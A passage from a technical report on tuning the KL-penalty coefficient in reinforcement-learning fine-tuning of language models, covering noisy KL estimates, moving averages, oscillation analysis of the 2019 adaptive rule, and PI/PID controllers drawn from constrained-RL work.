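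Shah and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with samples that were 5, 10 or 20 updates old, using a β of 0.005. Both stable options helped steady training that otherwise broke down. These results support small penalties more than the Kevin and Tmax results in the previous section do, although the task was a short arithmetic puzzle rather than long tool use. Higher β generally hurt performance in their on-policy math runs, and none of the experiments used a controller.

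### Trading noise for delay

If a reading is still too noisy, the usual remedy is an exponential moving average. After each update, the code keeps a fraction $a$ of the old average and adds $1-a$ of the new reading:

$$m_t = a\,m_{t-1} + (1-a)\,x_t$$

A decay factor $a$ close to 1 makes the drift estimate smoother but slower to reflect changes. The following figures assume that errors in successive batches are independent.

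| Decay factor | Updates to cover 63% of a change | Noise remaining | Reading 10 updates after KL jumps from 0.2 to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 0 | 100% | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | About 10 | 23% | 0.27 |
| 0.99 | About 100 | 7% | 0.21 |

Raising the moving average's decay from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the lag by ten but cuts the noise only by about three. The lag is especially harmful while drift is growing. If KL rises by 0.001 nats per update, an average with a decay of 0.99 runs 0.1 nats behind, so the controller receives a value of 0.2 nats when the policy's KL has reached 0.3. Delay also lowers the gain at which the loop starts to oscillate.

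A better estimator reduces noise without adding delay, so it should be tried before averaging. In Schulman's low-drift example, k1 has a standard error of 125% of the true KL with a batch of 256 samples. Averaging with a decay of 0.99 reduces that to 9%, but k3 achieves 9% on the first batch without averaging. At higher drift, where k1 and k3 are almost equally noisy, a larger batch or the Rao–Blackwellized estimator can reduce noise without the delay of averaging.

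Averaging does nothing for bias. A top-k mismatch that reads −0.59 will still read −0.59 after smoothing.

The average's starting value also matters. If a run resumes from a checkpoint with a KL of 0.2 but resets the average to zero, then with a decay of 0.99 the average is still only 0.08 after 50 updates, and the controller will have been lowering β all that time. Saving the average with the checkpoint prevents this, as does starting it at the first new KL measurement.

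### Checks before closing the loop

All of these checks work with β held constant and the controller switched off.

1. Measure KL before the first update. The policy and the reference are still the same model, so every log ratio should be zero apart from rounding error. Anything larger suggests that the two copies differ in software, precision or prompt formatting. Store log-probabilities in 32-bit precision: in the 16-bit format bfloat16, neighbouring values between 2 and 4 are 0.016 apart, which is close to a typical per-token drift. Amos shows that even 32-bit arithmetic loses differences of around $10^{-8}$, but those are far too small to affect a controller.

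2. Print the generation settings that the sampler really uses, since frameworks sometimes inherit them from a model's configuration file. Hugging Face recommends plain sampling with top-k off, top-p (which keeps only the likeliest tokens up to a total probability) at 1.0, and no minimum length. If the run needs truncation, renormalize. If it samples at a temperature other than 1, apply the same temperature when scoring.

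3. Log the average of $e^{-s}$ over sampled tokens. It should be close to 1, and in the top-k example it is 1.8. Rare tokens make this average jumpy, so look for a persistent offset.

4. Compare the sampler's log-probabilities with the trainer's. The training library verl logs the average difference at every step, according to *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026). This catches stale weights and precision problems but can miss truncation, because the inference engine vLLM by default returns probabilities from before it truncates, as Wang, Steeves and Liu point out.

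5. Plot KL per token, KL per response and response length together, and write down which KL the target refers to.

6. Freeze the weights, draw several batches and take the standard deviation of the KL readings. If it is 0.05, a controller can't usefully respond to a single error of 0.02.

7. Raise β several-fold in a short run. Drift should end up lower than in an otherwise identical run at the old value. If it doesn't, the penalty may not be reaching the gradient, as happens with k1 in the loss.

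8. Set an alarm for readings that no adjustment of β should try to correct. Lambert notes that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. The same goes for one that stays below zero by more than the noise measured in step 6.

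## Predicting when a single coefficient controller will oscillate

Even with an accurate KL reading, the controller can overcorrect and make the run unsteady. Whether it does depends mainly on its gain and on the policy lag. For the rule that Ziegler and colleagues introduced in 2019, which training libraries still copy, a few lines of algebra can roughly predict whether the controller will overcorrect.

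### The 2019 rule

After each batch, the rule expresses the gap between measured KL and the target T as a fraction of the target. It limits that fraction to 0.2 in either direction, then changes β in proportion:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - T}{T},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right) \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + K e_t)$$

Ziegler and colleagues set the gain K to 0.1. With a target of 6 nats, a reading of 6.6 raises β by 1%. Any reading of 7.2 or more raises it by 2%, the most the clip allows, so β needs at least 35 updates to double.

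They called this a "log-space proportional controller", and Lambert repeats the name. Taking logarithms shows why it is misleading. For small steps $\ln(1 + Ke)$ is very nearly $Ke$, so

$$\ln \beta_t \approx \ln \beta_0 + K \sum_{i<t} e_i$$

The penalty depends on the sum of all past errors, so the controller uses integral action. A proportional controller would set $\ln\beta$ from the current error alone, and β would return to its starting value as soon as KL reached the target.

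Because the rule accumulates errors, β can settle only when the error is zero. For the same reason, β peaks only when KL returns to the target, and it then pushes KL below the target.

Library code usually replaces K with a horizon. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reprints the original OpenAI class, which multiplies β by

$$1 + e_t \cdot \frac{n}{\text{horizon}}$$

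The listed settings for the style tasks are an initial β of 0.15, a target of 6 and a horizon of 10,000. If n counts sampled responses, those tasks' batches of 1,024 responses give a gain of K = 0.102, which matches the paper. Doubling the batch size then doubles the gain unless the horizon also doubles.

The opposite mistake is easier to make. OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.kl_controller* has the same formula but describes n as the number of training steps taken. A user who passes 1 per update and keeps a horizon of 10,000 gets K = 0.0001, and β would need about 35,000 updates to double. (The Hugging Face post also describes the KL as running between the current and the previous policy. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* documentation has it right, with the initial policy as the reference.)

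### How far drift moves when β changes

The model that follows is an illustration, not a published result. It starts with where KL would settle if β stayed constant.

As described earlier, the best policy for a given β multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. The formula is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to statistical physics and to control theory from the 2000s. Suppose that rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance s². Multiplying by $e^{r/\beta}$ and completing the square gives

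$$e^{-(r-m)^2/2s^2}\, e^{r/\beta} \;\propto\; e^{-(r-m-s^2/\beta)^2/2s^2}$$

So the penalty leaves the spread of rewards alone and lets the mean rise by $s^2/\beta$. Two normal distributions with the same variance and means d apart have a KL of $d^2/2s^2$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{eq}} = \frac{s^2}{2\beta^2}$$

Doubling β cuts equilibrium drift to a quarter. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to a variance of 1 over the reference model's outputs, so the formula gives an equilibrium β of 0.29 for a target of 6 nats and 0.22 for 10 nats. Both figures are probably too high, because the variance of 1 includes differences between prompts, and the policy can't exploit those since it doesn't choose its prompts.

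Real rewards aren't normally distributed. A more general result comes from *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026), which proves that the derivative of this KL with respect to $1/\beta$ equals $1/\beta$ times the variance of reward under the tilted policy. Rearranged, it says that a 1% rise in β lowers equilibrium KL by G%, where

$$G = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}[r]}{\beta^2\, \mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{eq}}}$$

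For normal rewards, G is always 2. In the two-answer example, G falls as drift approaches its maximum, from 1.9 when β is 2 to 1.3 when β is 0.5 and 0.5 when β is 0.25. A long upper tail raises G. If rewards follow an exponential distribution and β is twice their standard deviation, G is 3.3. The calculations below use a G of 2, and anyone with a better estimate can replace 2K with GK throughout.

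### Adding the policy's lag

The policy takes time to reach its new equilibrium. Let β* be the value of β that would hold KL exactly on target, and define two small deviations: $x = \ln(\beta/\beta^*)$, how far the penalty is off, and $y$, the relative error in KL. If β stayed put, y would settle at −2x. Suppose that on each update it covers a fraction 1/τ of the remaining distance, where τ is the policy lag. Then, ignoring the clip for now,

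$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \frac{-2x_t - y_t}{\tau} \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + K y_t$$

To see how such a pair behaves, look for solutions in which every update multiplies both deviations by the same number z. The second equation then gives $(z-1)x = Ky$, and substituting it into the first gives

$$(z-1)\left(z-1+\frac{1}{\tau}\right) + \frac{2K}{\tau} = 0$$

or, multiplied out,

$$z^2 - \left(2 - \frac{1}{\tau}\right)z + 1 - \frac{1-2K}{\tau} = 0$$

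The loop oscillates if the two solutions are complex numbers, which happens when $(2 - 1/\tau)^2$ is less than four times the constant term. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

$$\tau > \frac{1}{8K}$$

The swings die out if z has a magnitude below 1. For a complex pair of solutions, the squared magnitude is the constant term, $1 - (1-2K)/\tau$, which is below 1 exactly when K is below 0.5. The same limit on K applies when the solutions are real.

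At the 2019 gain of 0.1, the loop oscillates whenever the lag exceeds 1.25 updates. A language model's policy will almost certainly be slower than that, so it is more useful to predict how long the swings last. With a lag of 100 updates, z has magnitude 0.996, so a swing shrinks to 37% of its size in 249 updates. The angle of z is 0.0446 radians per update, so a full cycle takes 141 updates. β trails KL by a quarter of a cycle, about 35 updates.

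| Gain K | Lag τ | Period | Decay time (to 37%) | Size of each peak relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 45 | 24 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 141 | 249 | 57% |
| 0.1 | 300 | 244 | 749 | 72% |
| 0.3 | 100 | 81 | 499 | 85% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 473 | 203 | 10% |

For slow policies, two approximations reproduce most of the table: the period is close to $2\pi\sqrt{\tau/2K}$ and the decay time to $2\tau/(1-2K)$.

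Whether this matters depends on the length of the run. At a lag of 100, the 1,950 updates of a 2019-style run would cover almost 14 cycles, and the swings would shrink to about 2% of their initial size by the halfway point. A 300-update run would cover two cycles and end with swings at 30% of their initial size.

Lowering the gain enough to remove the oscillation isn't practical with this rule. At a lag of 100, K would have to be below 0.00125. The clip would then limit changes in β to 0.025% per update, and doubling β would take about 2,800 updates, which is longer than the whole style run. Extra control terms can add damping with less loss of speed.

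### Averaging and stale samples

The stability limit of 0.5 looks generous, but it assumes that the controller sees the current KL. Suppose it acts on an exponential moving average with decay factor a instead. The average contributes one more multiplier, and the equation for z becomes a cubic:

$$(z-1)\left(z-1+\frac{1}{\tau}\right)(z-a) + \frac{2K(1-a)z}{\tau} = 0$$

The standard stability test for a cubic (the Jury test) reduces to

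$$K < \frac{1}{2}\left[1 - a\left(1-\frac{1}{\tau}\right)\right]$$

Without averaging, a is zero and the limit is still 0.5. With a decay of 0.9, the limit falls to 0.054 at a lag of 100 and to 0.05 for very slow policies. With a decay of 0.99 and a lag of 100, it is 0.01. According to this model, adding a moving average with a decay of 0.9 to the 2019 controller while leaving K at 0.1 would therefore make a stable loop unstable. Each swing would be about 60% larger than the last, with a period of 151 updates.

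The average also does little to reduce noise in this loop, because the rule accumulates errors and so already averages them. If each reading has an independent error of 10% of the target, the true KL of a slow policy fluctuates by only about 3.5% with K at 0.1 and no added average. Most of the remaining noise is near the loop's own slow frequency, where a 0.9 average removes hardly any of it. The average also weakens the damping. At a gain of 0.03 and a lag of 100, the loop is stable with or without the average, but adding it increases the fluctuation by nearly half.

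Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, found a similar effect in a small classification problem with 70 constraints, each with its own penalty coefficient. When they updated the coefficients with momentum of 0.9, which amounts to accumulating a moving average of the error, the coefficients did not converge to the right values at any step size they tried. A small enough gain always works in the model, but their test was harsher because it had many coupled coefficients and an optimizer that itself used momentum.

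*Pixelis* (2026), which trains 8-billion-parameter models to reason about images, uses a KL controller with such a filter. The controller smooths KL per token with a decay of 0.9 and multiplies β by one plus several terms, the first of which is 0.30 times the error. That error is measured in nats rather than as a fraction of the 0.15 target, so the equivalent K is 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.045, just under the limit.

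The Pixelis rule also has a term that accumulates past errors a second time, which makes the linear loop unstable. Yet Pixelis chose its gains to keep overshoot below 10% in its own checks. Either the clip on the accumulated sum and the limits on β did much to contain the overshoot, or KL in those runs did not respond to β as the model assumes. Both possibilities are good reasons to treat the stability limits above as approximate.

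Delay from old samples has much the same effect. If KL is measured on responses d updates old, the limit for a slow policy is about $1/(2(d+1))$. Tmax allowed a four-step lag between its sampler and its trainer, which would make the limit 0.1, so a controller with the 2019 gain would be right at the limit.

### What the clip changes

This algebra applies only to errors under 20%. The controller clips larger errors, so β changes by 2% per update whether KL is 1.2 times the target or five times. The clip therefore lowers the effective gain for large swings.

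If a loop is stable at its own gain and at every lower gain, as the unfiltered loop is, clipping slows large swings but does not make them grow. If the loop is unstable, clipping limits how large the swings become. In the filtered example with K at 0.1, swings grow until the clip has reduced the effective gain to 0.054, then continue at a constant size. A standard approximation for clipped loops gives swings of a little under half the target in each direction, with a period of around 200 updates. The logged values can therefore stay bounded even when a clipped controller is unstable.

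Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, reports the same kind of outcome with a different limit. Preventing a multiplier from going below zero turned a growing oscillation into a steady cycle.

The clip matters most at the start of a run, when the policy is identical to the reference model and KL is zero. This produces a large error, so the controller lowers β as fast as the clip allows, even if the initial β was right.

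In a simulation of the model with the clip in place, a lag of 100 and β starting at the correct value, KL reaches the target after 44 updates. By then β has fallen to 43% of the correct value. KL peaks at 1.6 times the target around update 76, while β climbs at 2% per update. β then overshoots to almost three times the correct value, and KL falls to about 0.7 times the target near update 210. A team could prevent most of this by holding β constant until KL first gets near the target.

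Hugging Face's reproduction of the 2019 code had a larger spike. With GPT-2 XL on the sentiment task, KL reached 17.5 nats in one seed, against the listed target of 6. Hugging Face's post attributes such spikes to PyTorch's version of the Adam optimizer, which made much larger early updates than the original TensorFlow version. After the first two passes over a batch, the KL between the old and new policies was about six times as large with PyTorch's version as with TensorFlow's. This cause is outside the controller, but the clip limits how fast the controller can respond. By the Gaussian formula, β must rise by a factor of 1.7 to bring KL from 17.5 nats back to 6. That takes 27 updates at the fastest rate the clip allows, and the policy then needs time to respond.

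### The general result: a policy and its multiplier form an oscillator

The tendency to oscillate appears whenever one process minimizes an objective while another accumulates the violation of a constraint, so it isn't limited to KL or to the 2019 rule. Platt and Barr showed this for neural networks in 1988. The derivation takes only a few lines in the notation of *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020).

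Let x now stand for the model's weights, f(x) for the quantity to minimize and g(x) for the amount by which the constraint is off. In fine-tuning, f would be minus the reward and g would be KL minus the target. The weights follow the gradient of f plus λ times g, and the multiplier λ accumulates g at rate α:

$$\dot{x} = -\nabla f - \lambda \nabla g \qquad \dot{\lambda} = \alpha\, g(x)$$

Differentiate the first equation with respect to time and substitute the second for $\dot\lambda$:

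$$\ddot{x} + A\dot{x} + \alpha\, g(x)\nabla g = 0 \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g$$

This is the equation of a mass on a spring with friction. The constraint violation acts as the spring, pulling the weights back harder the further they move, and α sets its stiffness. A acts as the friction and combines the curvatures of the objective and the constraint.

In *Constrained Differential Optimization*, Platt and Barr prove convergence using an energy function. With α = 1, the energy is the sum of a kinetic term, half the squared speed of the weights, and a potential term, half the squared constraint violation. This energy falls at the rate $\dot{x}^{\top}A\dot{x}$. If A is positive definite, so that it damps motion in every direction, and the weights and multiplier stay bounded, the system loses its energy and settles with the constraint satisfied.

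Without enough curvature in the objective, oscillations are not damped. In one example, a network that decodes noisy signals, the objective was linear and so had no curvature, and the method oscillated without damping. Adding a quadratic penalty on the violation fixed this, and penalty strengths from 0.02 to 2 all worked. The fine-tuning counterpart is a policy held back mainly by the KL term. Most of the damping then comes from $\lambda\nabla^2 g$, which shrinks with the penalty, so a run with a small β may respond more slowly and be less well damped.

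With one weight, an objective of curvature $a$ and a constraint of slope $c$, the equation becomes $\ddot{x} + a\dot{x} + \alpha c^2 x = 0$, whose solution oscillates when the integral gain $\alpha$ exceeds $a^2/(4c^2)$. Sohrabi and colleagues work through the case where $a$ and $c$ both have magnitude 1. At a gain of 1, the system is underdamped and oscillates as it converges. By the formula above, the oscillations disappear once the gain is reduced to 0.25, where the system is critically damped.

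This continuous version converges at any gain as long as the curvature is positive. A stability limit appears only when the updates come in finite steps. Baelde analyses the finite-step version, with a policy step size η and a multiplier step size α, and finds that it is stable when $\alpha c^2 < a$ and oscillates when $\alpha/\eta > a^2/4c^2$. Setting $\eta a = 1/\tau$ and $\alpha c^2/a = 2K$ turns these into the two conditions derived above, K < 0.5 and τ > 1/(8K).

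The step-size ratio is r = α/η. Convergence proofs for constrained reinforcement learning usually assume that r is small, so that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. Baelde found default ratios of up to 117 in two widely used safe-learning codebases and up to 167 in a third, so the proofs don't cover the way people run these methods. These ratios are nominal, and the oscillation threshold also depends on the task's curvature and slope, so they don't prove that a given run will oscillate.

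### A larger gain can make the swings smaller

The clearest experimental evidence comes from Stooke and colleagues, who trained simulated robots to reach goals while keeping the cost of collisions under a limit, using a multiplier that accumulated the excess cost. In most of the environments, the cost oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly. The cost and the multiplier were a quarter of a cycle apart, as expected from integral control.

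Raising the integral gain shortened the period of the oscillations, which also agrees with the model. But the oscillations shrank as the gain rose and eventually disappeared, whereas the table above shows them damping more slowly at higher gains.

The two findings are compatible because one concerns the size of the swings and the other their number. In the linear model with a lag of 100, pushing β 10% away from its correct value throws KL off by about 4% at a gain of 0.1 and about 9% at a gain of 0.01. The higher-gain controller starts correcting the error sooner but takes more cycles to settle. Early correction can matter more than settling in fewer cycles during training, because the policy keeps learning and disturbing the loop.

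Higher gains made the controller faster, but at the highest gains in the robot experiments, the multiplier jumped between extremes from one iteration to the next and the robots earned less reward.

Another result from the same work by Stooke and colleagues favours the 2019 rule. They used an additive update, $\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \alpha(\mathrm{KL}_t - T)$ in this report's notation. As a fraction of λ, each step is $\alpha T/\lambda$ times the relative error, so $\alpha T/\lambda$ corresponds to K. Multiplying all rewards by ten makes the required λ ten times larger and divides this gain by ten. They saw this effect in their learning curves, which changed drastically with reward scale until they rescaled the gradients. The 2019 rule multiplies β, so its K does not depend on reward scale.

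### What the linear model leaves out

The weakest assumption is that the response has a single lag. Ziegler and colleagues' policies were still short of the best reward for their KL after two million samples, so at least part of the response is much slower than 100 updates. Some simple habits of style may change within ten. A mixture of fast and slow responses doesn't have a single period or decay time. The lag also depends on the learning rate, which the 2019 code reduces to zero over the run. As the learning rate falls, τ grows and the same controller takes longer to settle.

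The model also treats the correct β as fixed. In a real run, the correct β moves because the reward distribution shifts as the policy learns, and in some runs the team retrains the reward model partway through. The controller therefore always lags somewhat behind the correct value. If the loop's own properties vary periodically, that variation can strengthen the oscillation. Baelde's paper is mainly about this effect.

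Random noise can't make a stable linear loop unstable, but it keeps restarting the swings, so KL may waver at roughly the natural period for the whole run. On a plot, this is hard to tell from a sustained oscillation.

The predicted period is less sensitive to errors in the estimated lag τ than the model's other predictions are. It varies with the square root of τ, so a fourfold error in τ changes it only twofold. The period also offers a simple test of whether the controller is causing the oscillation. Quadrupling K in a second run, while keeping it below the stability limit, should make the swings about twice as frequent. If their timing stays the same, the controller is probably not driving them.

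## Choosing the control terms and their gains

The 2019 controller only accumulates errors, so it swings around its target when the policy is slow. Control engineers usually add a proportional term, which responds to the current error, and sometimes a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing. Adding the proportional term to the integral term, which accumulates errors, gives PI control, and including the derivative term as well gives PID control.

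Writing $\Delta_t = \mathrm{KL}_t - T$ for the error in nats and $I_t$ for the running sum of errors, the main rules are:

| Rule | Update | Effect on damping |
|---|---|---|
| PPO band rule | Double β if KL > 1.5T, halve it if KL < T/1.5 | None |
| Multiplier ascent | $\lambda_{t+1} = \max(0,\ \lambda_t + K_I \Delta_t)$ | None |
| PI control | $\lambda_t = \max(0,\ K_P \Delta_t + K_I I_t)$ | $K_P$ adds damping |
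| PID control | PI plus $K_D \max(0,\ \mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{t-1})$ | $K_P$ adds damping; $K_D$ resists fast rises |

### Rules that only accumulate

PPO's band rule is a crude form of integral action. It doubles β when KL rises above 1.5 times the target and halves β when KL falls below 0.67 times the target, so ln β accumulates steps of 0.69. β stays fixed while KL is between these limits, so small noise can't disturb it, but KL can settle anywhere in that range.

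The rule may also never settle. If KL falls with the square of β, as in the Gaussian formula, doubling β cuts KL to a quarter, but the top of the band is only 2.25 times the bottom, so KL can jump over the band. For example, if KL is 1.6 times the target, doubling β cuts it to 0.4 times the target, which is below the band. The rule then halves β, and KL returns to 1.6 times the target. For about 40% of starting values, no sequence of doublings and halvings brings KL into the band. In a real run, a single update rarely produces the full effect of a new β, which makes this cycle less likely.

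Schulman and colleagues designed the rule for KL per update, which responds to β almost at once, but drift from a fixed reference responds much more slowly. With a policy lag of 100 updates, seven readings in a row above the band multiply β by 128 before the policy has completed 7% of its response to the first change.

Multiplier ascent takes smaller steps but has the same weakness. So does the smoother rule in *PowerGenie* (2026), a paper on designing power converters. That rule multiplies β by $e^{\alpha \Delta_t}$, so the errors accumulate in ln β. This makes it integral control, like the 2019 rule, although the paper calls it "smooth proportional control".

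### What the proportional term does

In the mass-and-spring picture from the previous section, a proportional term acts as extra friction. When the weights move in a direction that raises KL, the multiplier rises immediately and pushes against the movement, and the faster they move, the harder it pushes. Stooke and colleagues derive the new equation:

$$\ddot{x} + (A + K_P \nabla g \nabla g^{\top})\dot{x} + \alpha\, g(x) \nabla g = 0$$

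The added matrix can only increase friction. With one weight of curvature 1 and a constraint of slope 1, oscillation begins at an integral gain of 0.25 without the matrix. Setting $K_P$ to 1 raises that threshold to 1.

The KL model shows what this could be worth in fine-tuning. Let $e_t$ be the error as a fraction of the target, and let the controller set

$$\ln\beta_t = \ln\beta_0 + P e_t + K\sum_{i<t} e_i$$

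The equation for z keeps its form, except that $1/\tau$ becomes $(1+2P)/\tau$:

$$(z-1)\left(z-1+\frac{1+2P}{\tau}\right) + \frac{2K}{\tau} = 0$$

The largest integral gain that avoids oscillation is now $K = (1+2P)^2/8\tau$. For a lag of 100 updates:

| P | Largest K without oscillation | Updates to settle | Immediate change in ln β from a 10% reading error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00125 | 1,170 | 0.0001 |
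| 1 | 0.011 | 390 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 230 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.151 | 100 | 0.50 |

The settling time is the number of updates the accumulated part of ln β takes to come within 2% of its new value after the required β changes suddenly. With integral control alone, it is about 1,170 updates, far longer than a 300-update run. Adding a proportional gain of P = 2 cuts it to about 230. Allowing a little overshoot shortens both times, but their ratio stays at 1 + 2P, which is five here.

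The proportional term also corrects the instability caused by a moving average. The loop in the previous section was unstable with K at 0.1 and a decay of 0.9. Setting P to 2 with the same average makes each swing about an eighth the size of the one before.

The proportional term also passes measurement noise into β. At P = 2, a reading that is 10% too high raises β by about 20% at once, and the next reading may send it back down. This jitter has little effect on the true KL because the policy changes slowly and averages it out. If each reading has an independent error of 10%, KL fluctuates by only about 1.5% of the target. But the jitter can still disrupt the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict future reward. If the code subtracts the penalty from the reward, the critic has to adjust its predictions every time β changes. Stooke and colleagues trained separate critics for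 reward and cost because the multiplier could change so quickly.

Smoothing only the proportional term is a good compromise. With a decay of 0.95, the jitter in β falls from 20% to about 3%, while settling time rises from 230 updates to about 300. The integral term can use raw readings, since summing them already averages out the noise.

So noise sets the limit on P. To find that limit, a team can measure the noise with frozen weights and divide the jitter it will accept in β by the measured noise. K then follows from the formula above. Unless the code clips the error, a large P cuts β too sharply at the start of a run. KL begins at zero, so $e_t$ is −1, and P = 2 cuts β to 14% of its starting value on the first update. Clipping the error at 20%, as the 2019 rule does, means that the first update reduces β by only a third.

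The derivative term is less useful in this model. Adding D times the change in $e_t$ has the same effect as lengthening the policy lag from τ to τ + 2D, which makes KL respond more slowly without adding friction. A real policy with several different lags might benefit more from this term.

### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues tested these terms on the robot tasks from the Safety Gym suite described in the previous section. The robots range from a simple point to Doggo, a four-legged machine with 12 joints. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the limit applies to the total cost over the episode.

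Integral control alone produced the oscillations described earlier, with the cost and the multiplier 90 degrees out of phase. In one of the harder Doggo tasks, adding a proportional gain of 1 damped the oscillations at all four cost limits, from 50 to 200.

In another Doggo task, the team varied the integral gain over several orders of magnitude, with proportional gains of 0, 0.25 and 1 and four runs at each setting. With either nonzero proportional gain, most oscillations became indistinguishable from noise once the integral gain exceeded 0.0001, and reward stayed fairly high up to about 0.1, a usable range of roughly a thousandfold. In all four environments where the team ran this sweep, PI control reduced total constraint violation for integral gains below 0.1.

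A very high integral gain also removes the oscillations, but it lowers reward. With an integral gain of 0.001 and some proportional control, most of the oscillation went away and the multiplier stayed fairly steady. According to the team, steady control lets the robot learn from its reward on every iteration instead of alternating between pursuing reward and avoiding cost.

Derivative control did better here than the KL model suggests. It removed the overshoot left by both integral and PI control, and it slowed the rise in cost when the team raised the limit partway through training. The derivative term acted only when costs were rising, and the team smoothed it and took differences over 15 iterations. However, in the derivation the term weakens the existing friction, and the paper warns that it may be prone to instability.

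These policies are small recurrent networks trained from random weights, not language models, and the controlled quantity is a cost from the environment, with no reference model. The argument for adding friction still applies to fine-tuning language models because it depends only on the form of the feedback loop, but the gain values do not transfer.

### Reward scale

Reward scale affects every term of an additive controller, so if every reward is ten times as large, the starting multiplier and all three gains must also be multiplied by ten. Stooke and colleagues tested this on the simplest robot by scaling rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10, with an integral gain of 0.001 and a proportional gain of 0.1. Multiplying the rewards by ten had the same effect on the learning curves as dividing the gains by ten.

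Their remedy is to multiply the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's size to the cost gradient's, so that a multiplier of 1 always gives the two equal weight. With this correction, the curves were nearly identical across the hundredfold range. They also tried basing the ratio on how far each gradient would move the policy in KL, but this worked less uniformly.

Like the 2019 rule, a PI controller that sets ln β from the relative error needs no such correction. Multiplying rewards by ten adds 2.3 to the required ln β but does not change P or K, so only the starting value of ln β has to change. This is a good reason to prefer this controller when the reward scale may drift during a run or when a team wants to reuse gains with another reward model.

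### Why momentum makes oscillation worse

Momentum is a standard way to speed up training. It keeps a decaying sum of past gradients and moves along that sum, so it seems natural to use it on the multiplier too. Sohrabi and colleagues show why this backfires. Their ν-PI controller is ordinary PI control with a moving average in the proportional term:

$$\xi_t = \nu\, \xi_{t-1} + (1-\nu)\, e_t \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_0 + \kappa_p\, \xi_t + \kappa_i \sum_{i \le t} e_i$$

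They prove that the two most common forms of momentum are special cases of this rule. For the classic version, Polyak momentum, with step size α and momentum coefficient m, the matching settings are

$$\nu = m \qquad \kappa_i = \frac{\alpha}{1-m} \qquad \kappa_p = -\frac{\alpha m}{(1-m)^2}$$

Momentum gives the controller a negative proportional gain, which reduces damping. At the usual momentum coefficient of 0.9, the proportional gain is −9 times the integral gain. When the violation is shrinking, a positive proportional term makes the multiplier rise more slowly or fall, whereas momentum makes it rise faster than plain ascent would.

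The same relation explains the moving-average limit in the KL model. Accumulating an average with a decay of 0.9 is equivalent to setting P to about −9K. The friction term 1 + 2P then reaches zero at K = 0.056, close to the exact limit of 0.054 for a lag of 100.

Their analysis of damping is narrower than the result on momentum. It covers quadratic problems with equality constraints in continuous time, and shows that changing $\kappa_p$ can move such a system between diverging, oscillating and settling without overshoot. For neural networks the evidence is experimental:

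- On the small classification problem with many constraints, only ν-PI found the correct multipliers, and only with $\kappa_p$ of at least 1. Larger values also widened the range of integral gains that worked.
- With a limit of 30% on the density of each layer of an image classifier, plain ascent overshot and left every layer between 5 and 28 points below the limit. ν-PI kept all layers within 2 points of it, and accuracy on test images was 86.2% against 84.1%.
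- On an income-prediction task with ten fairness constraints, an unsmoothed proportional term made the multipliers unstable, although the team measured the constraints on the whole training set once per epoch. With ν at 0.99, ν-PI reduced violations faster than plain ascent and reached a training accuracy of 92.4%, against 89%. Both ended with a maximum violation of about 1.7%.

The fairness result is the most relevant to KL control, where the readings are noisier because each comes from a single batch. Sohrabi and colleagues suggest starting with a proportional gain large enough to have a noticeable effect, then searching for the integral gain around a step size that works for plain gradient ascent.

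### What later work found

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, gave PI control the convergence theory it had lacked. The augmented Lagrangian method, which dates from 1969, adds a squared penalty on the constraint violation. Written for a KL target, the penalty terms and their gradient are

$$\beta(\mathrm{KL}-T) + \frac{c}{2}(\mathrm{KL}-T)^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \left[\beta + c(\mathrm{KL}-T)\right]\nabla \mathrm{KL}$$

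The squared penalty therefore acts on the weights exactly like a proportional term with gain c. For equality constraints, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that the two methods produce the same sequence of weights, given matching starting values. It follows that PI control with suitable gains converges locally to every well-behaved solution, including some that plain multiplier ascent can't reach. Oscillation disappears once the proportional gain exceeds some finite threshold. Too large a gain makes the problem ill-conditioned, which can slow convergence. The best gain depends on the unknown solution, so it still needs tuning. *SPPID* (2026) extends the correspondence to full PID control.

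The equivalence holds only if the weights take a single first-order step for each multiplier update. PPO usually takes several steps on each batch while β stays fixed, and only the first matches the augmented method. The robot experiments also took several steps per multiplier update, so the proof does not cover their success. A team that wants the guarantee can put the squared penalty directly in the loss, so that it affects every gradient step. SAFE's penalty on excess KL already has this form. Without an accumulating multiplier, however, it is only proportional control, and the penalty acts only while KL is somewhat above the tolerance.

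Friction is not always the deciding factor. Baelde trained agents on tasks whose conditions varied periodically, which can make the loop oscillate at half the frequency of the variation. Adding a proportional term doubled the strength of variation at which linear theory predicts this oscillation, from 0.15 to 0.30. In one setting above that threshold, the theory predicted the oscillation in at least 6 of 10 runs, but it appeared in none. At that strength, the multiplier was already hitting its floor of zero on every cycle, and that decided the outcome. The PID agents still responded to the variation itself, and recovered only a fifth to a quarter of the reward that agents with plain multiplier ascent had lost.

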